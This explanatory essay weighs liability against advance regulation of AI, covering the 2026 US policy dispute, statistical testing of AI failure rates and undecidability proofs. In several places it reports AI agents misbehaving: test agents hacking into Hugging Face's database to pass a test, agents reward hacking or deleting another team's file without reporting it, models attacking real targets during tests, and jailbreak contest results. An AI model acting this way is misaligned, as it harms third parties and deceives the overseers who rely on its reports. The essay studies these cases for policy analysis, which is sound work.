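# Does the unpredictability of AI behavior favor liability over rules set in advance?

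## The argument that unpredictable AI should be left to liability

Governments control dangerous activities mainly by setting requirements that people must meet before anything goes wrong, and by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. The balance between the two became a political issue for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when senior figures in and around the US administration argued that lawsuits against AI companies would do more for safety than new rules. One argument for that position is that nobody can tell in advance what an AI system will do, so officials have nothing sensible to check before its release, and the law should wait and make the developer pay for whatever harm follows.

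### Rules before harm, payment after it

A building code fixes the height of a staircase railing, and an inspector checks it before anyone moves in. If a visitor still falls through a loose railing, they can sue the owner for the medical bills. Lawyers call the building code an *ex ante rule*, a requirement that applies before any harm occurs. The owner's duty to pay is *ex post liability*, which arises after the harm, and the victim usually has to sue to enforce it. Liability still affects what people do beforehand, since an owner who expects to pay for falls has a reason to fix the railing.

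Rules set in advance vary in strictness. A safety standard alone lets anyone who meets it go ahead. *Licensing*, or pre-approval, is stricter because it forbids the activity until an authority permits it. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

Liability also comes in a weaker and a stronger form. Under *negligence*, injurers pay only if they took less care than the law required, which usually means less than a reasonable person would have taken. Under *strict liability*, they pay for the harm they caused, however careful they were. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) observes that when the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would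 have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, and to ask whether a company followed well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all. A strictly liable company has to consider that second question too, because it will pay for the harm even if it followed those practices.

(*Product liability*, a phrase that comes up constantly in the American debate, is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products. It mixes strict liability with tests that look a lot like negligence.)

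The choice between negligence and strict liability is separate from the choice between liability and regulation. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel first asks whether governments should handle AI through public regulation, tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) or a mixture of the two, and then whether liability should depend on fault. The mixed option is easy to forget in the discussion that follows.

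### The argument in four steps

Developers do not write out a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They train the system on data and then test it to find out what it does, and sometimes the answer surprises them. In one incident of 2026, which Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, recounts, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test system and into the database of another company, Hugging Face, in order to pass the test. Surprises like this supply the starting point of the argument:

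1. Nobody can predict in advance what an AI system will do.
2. An ex ante rule works only if somebody can predict the behavior that the rule is supposed to control.
3. Liability needs no prediction, because a court looks back at harm that has already happened.
4. Liability is therefore the better instrument, and governments should use it instead of licensing or approving AI systems in advance.

How far anyone can predict AI behavior is partly an empirical question about how well tests and forecasts have done so far. It is also a mathematical question, because computer scientists have proved that no single algorithm can answer certain questions correctly for every program, and some people take those proofs to rule out checking an AI system before its release.

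Regulators can write a rule in advance if they can predict the kind of harm it should prevent, even if they can't predict individual accidents. A building code can require high railings because people are known to fall over low ones, though no one can say who will fall. Regulators may or may not have this kind of general knowledge about AI, and developers may or may not know more than they do. Both questions matter a great deal in the economic theory that compares regulation with liability. An approval process might also produce some of the missing knowledge if it requires tests before release and monitoring afterward.

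Liability also depends on prediction, so the argument for it is weaker than it looks. Courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a developer deciding how much to spend on safety has to estimate the damages it might owe. If a judgment exceeds the developer's assets and insurance, it cannot compensate everyone harmed or fully deter the developer.

Finally, the conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. If those steps were all true, rules set in advance would fail, but liability might also fail for lack of evidence or money, even if it doesn't require prediction. Governments can also use both. Building owners must follow building codes and can still be sued, and in 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed combining the two approaches for AI, with lighter liability for systems that an agency had certified.

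### The American dispute of September and October 2026

The dispute began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down and suggested that the US government help coordinate safety standards and make them binding. Amodei also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss slowing down, according to a Chinese-language report by the news site 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea and told *Fortune* that governments should put guardrails around the technology.

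David Sacks, a presidential science adviser who was the White House "AI czar" until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". On licensing, he said, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

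Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the same side. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". In a television interview, he refused to give the companies what he called a liability shield. According to Pringle, he complained that people in the industry warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while wanting the government to take over the responsibility, which would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

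Neither man argues from unpredictability in these remarks. Bessent comes close to denying it. He called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said AI companies "can slow down any time they want to", which imply that the companies control what they make. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", which amounts to a fairly confident forecast that AI will be less dangerous than people fear.

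Both men object to an approval process that would replace liability, so that government approval would excuse the company. The objection is reasonable, but it applies only to one kind of approval process, because a legislature can write a license that leaves the company liable. Sacks is also open to some rules set in advance. 凤凰网 reports that he called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided that the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies.

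Others prefer liability for different reasons. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, fears that safety regulation would leave a few large firms in charge of public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley told witnesses that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked, "why don't we just let people sue you?" The journalist Josh Marshall, a critic of Sacks, thinks liability is the key issue because of externalities, the costs that a company imposes on other people and does not pay. Marshall's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, in Talking Points Memo, describes the last quarter century of Big Tech as a story of such costs.

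These arguments do not depend on AI being unpredictable. Even if a developer could predict everything its AI system would do, firms could still form a cartel around the licensing agency, the agency could still fall under their influence, and the developer could still leave strangers to bear the costs. Showing that AI is more predictable than people think would therefore not answer these arguments, and they do not support the four steps.

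The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied on September 17, after Sacks had circulated an interview with Lonsdale. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. He points out that commercial aviation has both regulation and liability, and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added the examples of cars, drugs and financial services, where companies face liability as well as government standards, verification and incident reporting.

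Marcus had made the case before, when Hawley questioned him as a witness in 2023. He told the senator that litigation "can take a decade or more" and that existing laws, written long before this technology, left gaps. For instance, he said nobody knew exactly how copyright applied to AI, or which law would apply to someone who produced false information in bulk. Hawley asked whether lawsuits would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said he thought they would, "in some ways". Marcus says Hawley has since come to support both liability and regulation.

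The aviation example is a strong objection to the idea that one must choose between liability and rules, but a weaker one to the claim that rules require prediction. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing fails, and regulators can write a standard around that number. A defender of the four steps will answer that no such number exists for AI. Marcus's point about gaps in the law seems harder for Sacks and Bessent to answer, because they are relying on existing liability law.

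Legal experts share that doubt. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer has to be. The developer and the customer both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other. Stanciuc adds that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to an agent that acted by itself. Weil warned in an interview with Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person would face prosecution, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

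In an example from Weil's own article, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks, so even a careful user would neither prevent the theft nor notice it. The victims can sue the developer, but in Rhode Island, whose law Weil discusses, they would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury. Because the agent's behavior was unpredictable, they may have no such precaution to point to, and the lawsuit would then fail. New legislation could close the gap, and bills in Congress would try, but that would no longer be leaving AI to existing law.

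The European Union is only a partial precedent for leaving AI to liability, because it also sets rules in advance. Constantin presents the EU as having reached Sacks's conclusion first, since its new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product under strict liability. But the EU also has the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets requirements for them in advance.

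### Versions that do start from ignorance

Among the law journals and policy essays, Weil's article comes closest to the four steps. He wrote it in answer to Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, who had argued that it was too early to rely on tort law because society's norms about AI were still forming and "the technology itself is not yet fully understood". Weil accepts this premise but argues that it favors liability. To pass a strict rule, a legislature needs some agreement on how large the risk is and how much it is worth spending to reduce it. Experts on AI disagree widely about this, so the rules are likely to be either too weak or too strict. An approval agency has the same trouble, since it must separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while the underlying estimates are still in dispute. Liability requires no such agreement, because what developers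 pay depends on the injuries their systems cause.

This is a good argument, but its assumptions differ from those of the four steps. Weil starts from disagreement about the size of the risk, which can persist even where people can predict much of a system's behavior. He also holds that AI companies are best placed to find the right safety measures, from design changes to pre-release tests. This assumes that developers can foresee a fair amount, or at least more than regulators can. If neither developers nor regulators know how dangerous a system is, that part of the case for liability is much weaker.

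*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) makes a closely related argument. It proposes relying mainly on liability for harmful outcomes, where the EU's AI Act relies mainly on limits set in advance. One reason it gives is that a single AI system can serve so many purposes that legislators cannot list the dangerous ones beforehand, which is a claim about prediction. Its other reason, that firms learn to game fixed rules, would apply even if AI were perfectly predictable.

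Tran's more recent *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the fullest scholarly statement of the premise. Tran says AI systems are hard to predict because some behavior emerges only at the level of the whole system, they keep adapting, their data keep changing, and their performance depends on where people use them. Tran argues that even a sophisticated catalogue of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once a system is in use. This uncertainty is Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that even the probabilities are unknown.

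From there, though, Tran draws a milder conclusion than the one in step 4. Tran argues that an *exclusive* emphasis on prevention is insufficient, and that governments and scholars should give more attention to what happens after harm occurs. Tran also notes that the same uncertainty has pushed regulators toward a form of prior control called sandboxes, supervised trials in which regulators and companies learn about a system together.

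Tran is no more confident about liability. Opaque systems, built and modified by many companies in a chain, make it hard for a victim to prove what caused the harm, who was careless or which part was defective, and Tran finds both strict and fault-based liability inadequate to deal with this problem. Some of the features that make AI behavior hard to predict also make it hard to explain afterward, which a court must do even if it doesn't need to predict anything.

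Other scholars link unpredictability to more control in advance. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) says that risk regulation like the AI Act's is a good way to deal with AI if it is seen as a revolutionary and unpredictable technology. He rejects that view of generative AI, however.

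## What can and cannot be predicted about an AI system

In a recent safety test, an AI agent (a system that works through a task by itself, step by step) had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the episode, which comes from tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. If someone says that nobody can predict what this agent will do, they could mean at least five things:

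- Nobody can predict a single output, such as whether the agent will delete that file on that occasion.
- Nobody can predict its failure rate on a known kind of task, such as the share of clean-up jobs in which it deletes something it shouldn't.
- Nobody can predict its very rare failures, such as something much worse that happens once in ten million jobs.
- Nobody can predict the abilities of the next model, which might be able to get into storage areas that this one can't.
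- Nobody can predict the harm that follows in the world, such as what the lost file costs the other team.

An AI system's failure rate is mostly predictable, even though its individual outputs mostly are not. Rare failures, new abilities and real-world harm are harder to judge.

### Single outputs

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and most agents, gives a probability to each possible next word and usually picks at random among the likely ones. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer once and a dangerous one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that a model that refuses a request almost every time can still give useful instructions for something dangerous if someone keeps repeating the request. If 1% of the answers to a request are dangerous, a user who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting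 at least one.

A developer can switch off a model's randomness and run it on an exact input to see the output. This doesn't help much before release, because the developer doesn't know exactly what users will type. It helps even less with an agent, because each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one.

People can measure the probability that an AI system will fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this directly, reporting 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts and calculating how often each prompt leads to a failure. A probability is enough for many purposes, including car insurance, where the insurer also doesn't know which customers will crash.

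### Failure rates on known kinds of task

Gray Swan calls what the file-deleting agent did *reward hacking*, or taking a shortcut to a good score without doing the job properly. According to Faisal, the company runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that covers 20 models on this measure. The figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

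| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Nobody could have predicted in which run GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat. But a company that wants an agent to manage its servers can see that Gemini 3.8 Flash would be a poor choice, and a regulator could write a maximum cheating rate into a rule. Each model had at least 125 runs, so luck can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, although it could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%. One model's rate is a poor guide to another's, even within a company. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a regulator would have to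 test each new version.

With enough runs, testers can measure much lower failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes tests of older models on variations of school mathematics problems, with a million runs per test. On one type of problem, an open model from OpenAI failed about once in 4,000 attempts and a model from Alibaba about once in 1,600. On an ordinary test of a few hundred questions, both would probably have scored 100%.

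The accuracy of these rates depends on how reliably cheating is detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, uses an automated monitor to check an agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own audit of cheating, in which human reviewers confirmed each reported case but may not have seen every case.

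### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer tests a system 10,000 times and it never fails. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of 10,000 clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would turn up less than 5% of the time. For other numbers of clean tests, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number.

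A popular system might handle 100 million uses in a short time. At a failure rate of three in 10,000, it would fail 30,000 times. The tests can't rule out that many failures, although they don't predict them. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests.

Running 300 million tests would be expensive but perhaps not absurd for short chatbot answers, but it is not feasible for agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run in one AISI cybersecurity test took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 million runs would cost about $50 billion.

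The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. One is that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only half, 10,000 tests with no detected failures leave an upper bound of 6 in 10,000. Another is that the tests are independent. A developer who tries 90 prompts 100 times each learns little about other prompts. Even if the 90 were a random sample and none ever failed, the upper bound on the share of other prompts that fail would be about 3 in 100.

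The weakest assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The bound applies only to the mix of situations from which the developer drew the tests, and no formula can convert it into a bound for a different mix. If 1% of real uses involve a situation that never came up in testing, and the system fails in half of those uses, the true failure rate is 5 in 1,000. That is almost 17 times the upper bound calculated from the tests, and it means 500,000 failures in 100 million uses. The developer's arithmetic would still be correct, and more tests from the same mix wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the system would have passed them all.

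A model's behavior in one test may not predict its behavior in another. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, would enter prohibited systems when its task was difficult. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of comparable tests. But GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of AISI's simulations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Both results can be correct, because the two organizations put the model in different situations.

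Even rewording the instructions can greatly change how often AI models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the strictest instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told more firmly not to. One earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of the difference comes from how the auditors counted. All of these rates are for cybersecurity tests, so a regulator who took one as a property of AI models in general would be badly misled.

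### Crash tests and AI tests

Some researchers think that test results for modern AI do not carry over to real use at all. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues this by comparing AI with cars. When a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, regulators can conclude that it would also protect them at 30 km/h. They don't have to test every speed, because they know from physics that a slower crash involves smaller forces. Drug regulators similarly use biology and chemistry to choose trial patients whose results should hold for future patients.

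Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators have no such theory for deep learning, the method behind all recent AI systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its data, but the system can do well by using patterns unrelated to the real task. Their example is a talking toy for children that has to refuse dangerous requests. If all the dangerous requests in the regulator's test contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, a toy that refuses whenever it hears "help" will get a perfect score. It will then answer a child who asks how to build a bomb without using that word.

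Stanovsky and colleagues cite question-answering systems that said "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test of a deep learning model indicates its future behavior, however large the test is.

I would split this into a strong claim about new situations and a weak one about familiar ones.

An AI system's clean record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in a new one. Physics lets regulators predict how a car will perform at speeds nobody has tested, but they have no comparable theory for AI. Cars have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a head-on crash test is a poor guide to side impacts, which regulators test separately.

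The claim is too strong for familiar situations. A pollster with a random sample can estimate how a country will vote without a theory of why people vote as they do. If the toy's regulator drew its test at random from what children say to such toys, dangerous requests without the word "help" would turn up as often as they do in real life, and a toy that relied on the word would fail. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, so the models end up fitted to the test, even when the test is hidden. This is a good objection to using the same test for years, but it has much less force against a fresh sample that the regulator draws after the developer has finished the model.

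Stanovsky and colleagues also call relying on liability alone inadequate. They cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, as an example of the danger of waiting for harm before acting. They propose that a human should oversee every decision in high-risk uses, however well the system does in tests, and that low-risk products should carry warning labels. Both rules would be set in advance, and neither requires anyone to predict what the system will do. This contradicts the second step of the argument, that a rule set in advance works only if somebody can predict the behavior.

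### Very rare failures

Developers can sometimes forecast failures that never occurred in their tests. Jones and colleagues do it in much the same way as engineers who estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests, say 1,000, and measure for each one the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A request can have a *p* of one in a million even if every answer so far has been harmless.
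2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises, and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of requests that score at least ψ. The statistics of extreme values gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end of many distributions.
4. Extend the line to a larger *n*, such as 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability. The result is a forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 requests.

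They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their settings, 72% were, but some misses were so large that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. In 72% of cases, against 34% for the straight-line method, it also underestimated the danger, which is the error that should most worry a safety regulator.

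A forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten can still settle a decision. If a developer can tolerate one failure in a billion uses and the forecast is one in 10,000, the failure rate would be too high even if it were 1,000 times lower than forecast.

The method has not been shown to solve the problem of changed environments. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in scale. They also tested power-seeking and similar behavior only with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

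Other researchers try to find rare failures with fewer runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain repetition takes too much computing power. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor signals inside the model while it writes and spend more of their runs on half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain repetition. Such methods could make the 300 million clean tests unnecessary in some cases, but only for failures that someone has already defined.

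Rare failures become more common when attackers look for them. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to break their safety rules, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. The most resistant model broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against that model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Only about a quarter of the contestants got any model to break its rules, so a system's failure rate under attack depends heavily on who is attacking it.

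### The abilities of the next model

Developers and testers forecast new abilities by extending the trend from earlier models and trying out early versions. In 2026, at least in cybersecurity, they correctly predicted the direction of progress but misjudged its speed.

AISI measures this ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no deliberate weak spot. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra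 in all 12. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off during the tests, so the public versions would not behave the same way. A misconfiguration also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Still, the testers who knew the range best had expected it to remain unsolved for longer, and the first models to solve it did so on every attempt.

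OpenAI had partly anticipated the jump. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model would reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a perfect average score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost no change in the ability to evade detection and no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI's later result on a different hardened network is a reason not to treat the lack of a successful attack in Irregular's test as proof that the model can't carry one out.

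For licensing, though, a much shorter forecast matters more. An authority that approves models before release needs to know what a model can do just before it goes on sale, not months earlier. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before OpenAI launched it, and that was enough time to discover an ability that surprised the testers.

### Harm in the world

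The expected harm from a system is roughly the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. Tests before release can give a reasonable estimate of the failure rate in familiar conditions, and a company can guess the number of uses from its sales. The average harm is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what the system is connected to and on whether anyone notices the failure in time. If agents cheated on 0.8% of jobs, they would cheat on 8,000 out of a million. Gray Swan's measure counts each of those once, whether the agent fooled a scoring program or destroyed another team's work.

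The harm from failures can grow while the failure rate stays the same, so a regulator who watched only the rate would miss the increase. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

Testers have also misjudged harm from models they were testing. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review. It presumably would have strengthened them earlier if it had expected the break-in. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests.

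Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against tens of thousands of further answers. Nobody can check a forecast of the harm from a catastrophic failure this way, because there are too few cases. OpenAI and AISI were testing their models because they knew the models could hack, but they had much less idea of who would get hurt, or how badly.

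## What undecidability theorems show about checking AI in advance

No number of passed tests can prove that an AI system will never fail. An inspector could instead study the program itself and try to prove that it will never do harm. This is easy for some programs, since one that prints a single harmless sentence and stops can't hurt anyone. But no single method works for every program, for reasons that go back to a proof from 1936.

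### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upward from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. The *halting problem* is to find an algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

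In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. Suppose one did, and call it H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, G, which takes the text of any program as its input and works like this:

1. G runs H to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
2. If H outputs "finishes", G runs forever.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", G finishes.

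No algorithm can always predict correctly whether a program will finish or run forever. If such an algorithm, H, existed, a program G could use it to predict what G will do when given its own text, and then do the opposite. G would run forever if H output that it finishes, and finish if H output that it runs forever, so H would be wrong either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalog that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and then does the opposite of what the entry says.

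Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. People can still answer such a question for many inputs. For example, programmers usually know whether their programs will finish.

### From finishing to doing harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will harm humans. Their proof is a *reduction*, which shows that any algorithm that could decide this could also be used to solve the halting problem.

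Suppose there were an algorithm, Harm, that took any program and correctly output whether it would ever do harm. Now take any program T with any input I. Someone who wants to know whether T finishes can write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions:

1. Run T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Then do something harmful, such as deleting a hospital's records.

HaltHarm reaches the second instruction only if T finishes, so running Harm on HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes. This would work for every T and every I, but Turing proved that no program can tell whether T finishes in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

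Even a short program that anyone can understand can have this problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks each even number from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof, so nobody currently knows whether the program will ever perform the forbidden operation.

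In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result. *Rice's theorem* shows that any question about what a program does is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an AI agent stays within its refund limit. The proof again uses a program that runs T first and shows the behavior in question only after T finishes. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, which a computer can answer by reading the text.

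### Superintelligence and legal compliance

Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether people could contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. A containment algorithm would have to stop the machine whenever it was going to harm people and let it run otherwise. They assume that such a machine could run any program, so the algorithm would have to determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people, which no algorithm can do.

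They also consider *formal verification*, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a specification. It works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it is useless for a superintelligence, because people would want the machine to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, which are too open-ended for such restrictions. But they accept that approximate methods might work, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also point out that people use smartphones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war.

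*AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable* (Brennan 2023) applies the halting problem to proposals to write down ethical norms and legally require AI systems to follow them. Brennan concludes that no algorithm would let a developer or regulator determine in advance, for every AI system and all the inputs it allows, whether the system will consistently comply, although they can determine this in some cases.

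This resembles the first half of the argument for liability, but Brennan does not make the second half. Brennan asks whether the legal system can "fill the gap" that computation leaves, and the answer so far is not encouraging, because lawyers have not settled which liability rules should apply to AI or how those rules would work in actual cases. Brennan adds that current legal proposals may be too hard to explain, and so fail one of the ethical norms that people want AI to meet.

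### Judging one system at a time

A month after Alfonseca and colleagues published their article, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, because engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't.

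CSER is right about the logic, but looking at one program at a time does not always help, because nobody knows whether the Goldbach program is safe. A regulator who had to rule on that program could refuse to approve it.

The theorem is about an algorithm that must correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. A licensing authority has an easier job, because it can refuse a program whenever it isn't sure. It will then turn away some harmless programs, but it need not approve any harmful ones. Pérez-Acle writes this as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where P is the set of all harmless programs, A is the set that the authority approves, and O is the set that it has a duty to approve. The theorem rules out A = P. If O is smaller than P, a computer may still be able to check whether a program belongs to some set between O and P.

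Some computer systems already work like this. The Linux operating system runs certain add-on programs in its core only if a component called the eBPF verifier can prove them safe. With *proof-carrying code*, the programmer must supply a proof of safety along with the program, so the system running it only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

Pérez-Acle proves that every such gatekeeper fails to approve infinitely many safe programs. He also tested a very crude rule on all the machines of one simple type. The rule refuses any machine that contains the forbidden operation anywhere. It never approved a harmful machine, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. An approval regime for AI could likewise keep many useful systems from the public. Whether that loss would be greater than the losses from relying on liability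 is an economic question that the theorem doesn't help to answer.

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never do harm, so an authority that required proof would have to refuse them all. It could instead accept weaker evidence, such as statistical tests. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of theorems about the limits of AI and concludes that the undecidability theorems rule out 100% guarantees. Few licensing systems demand such a guarantee; drug regulators, for example, approve medicines they know will injure some patients.

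Pérez-Acle's simulations also suggest that the problem is rare unless somebody creates it on purpose. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on the program's length. Watching for 32 steps missed at most 0.2%, and watching for 128 missed none.

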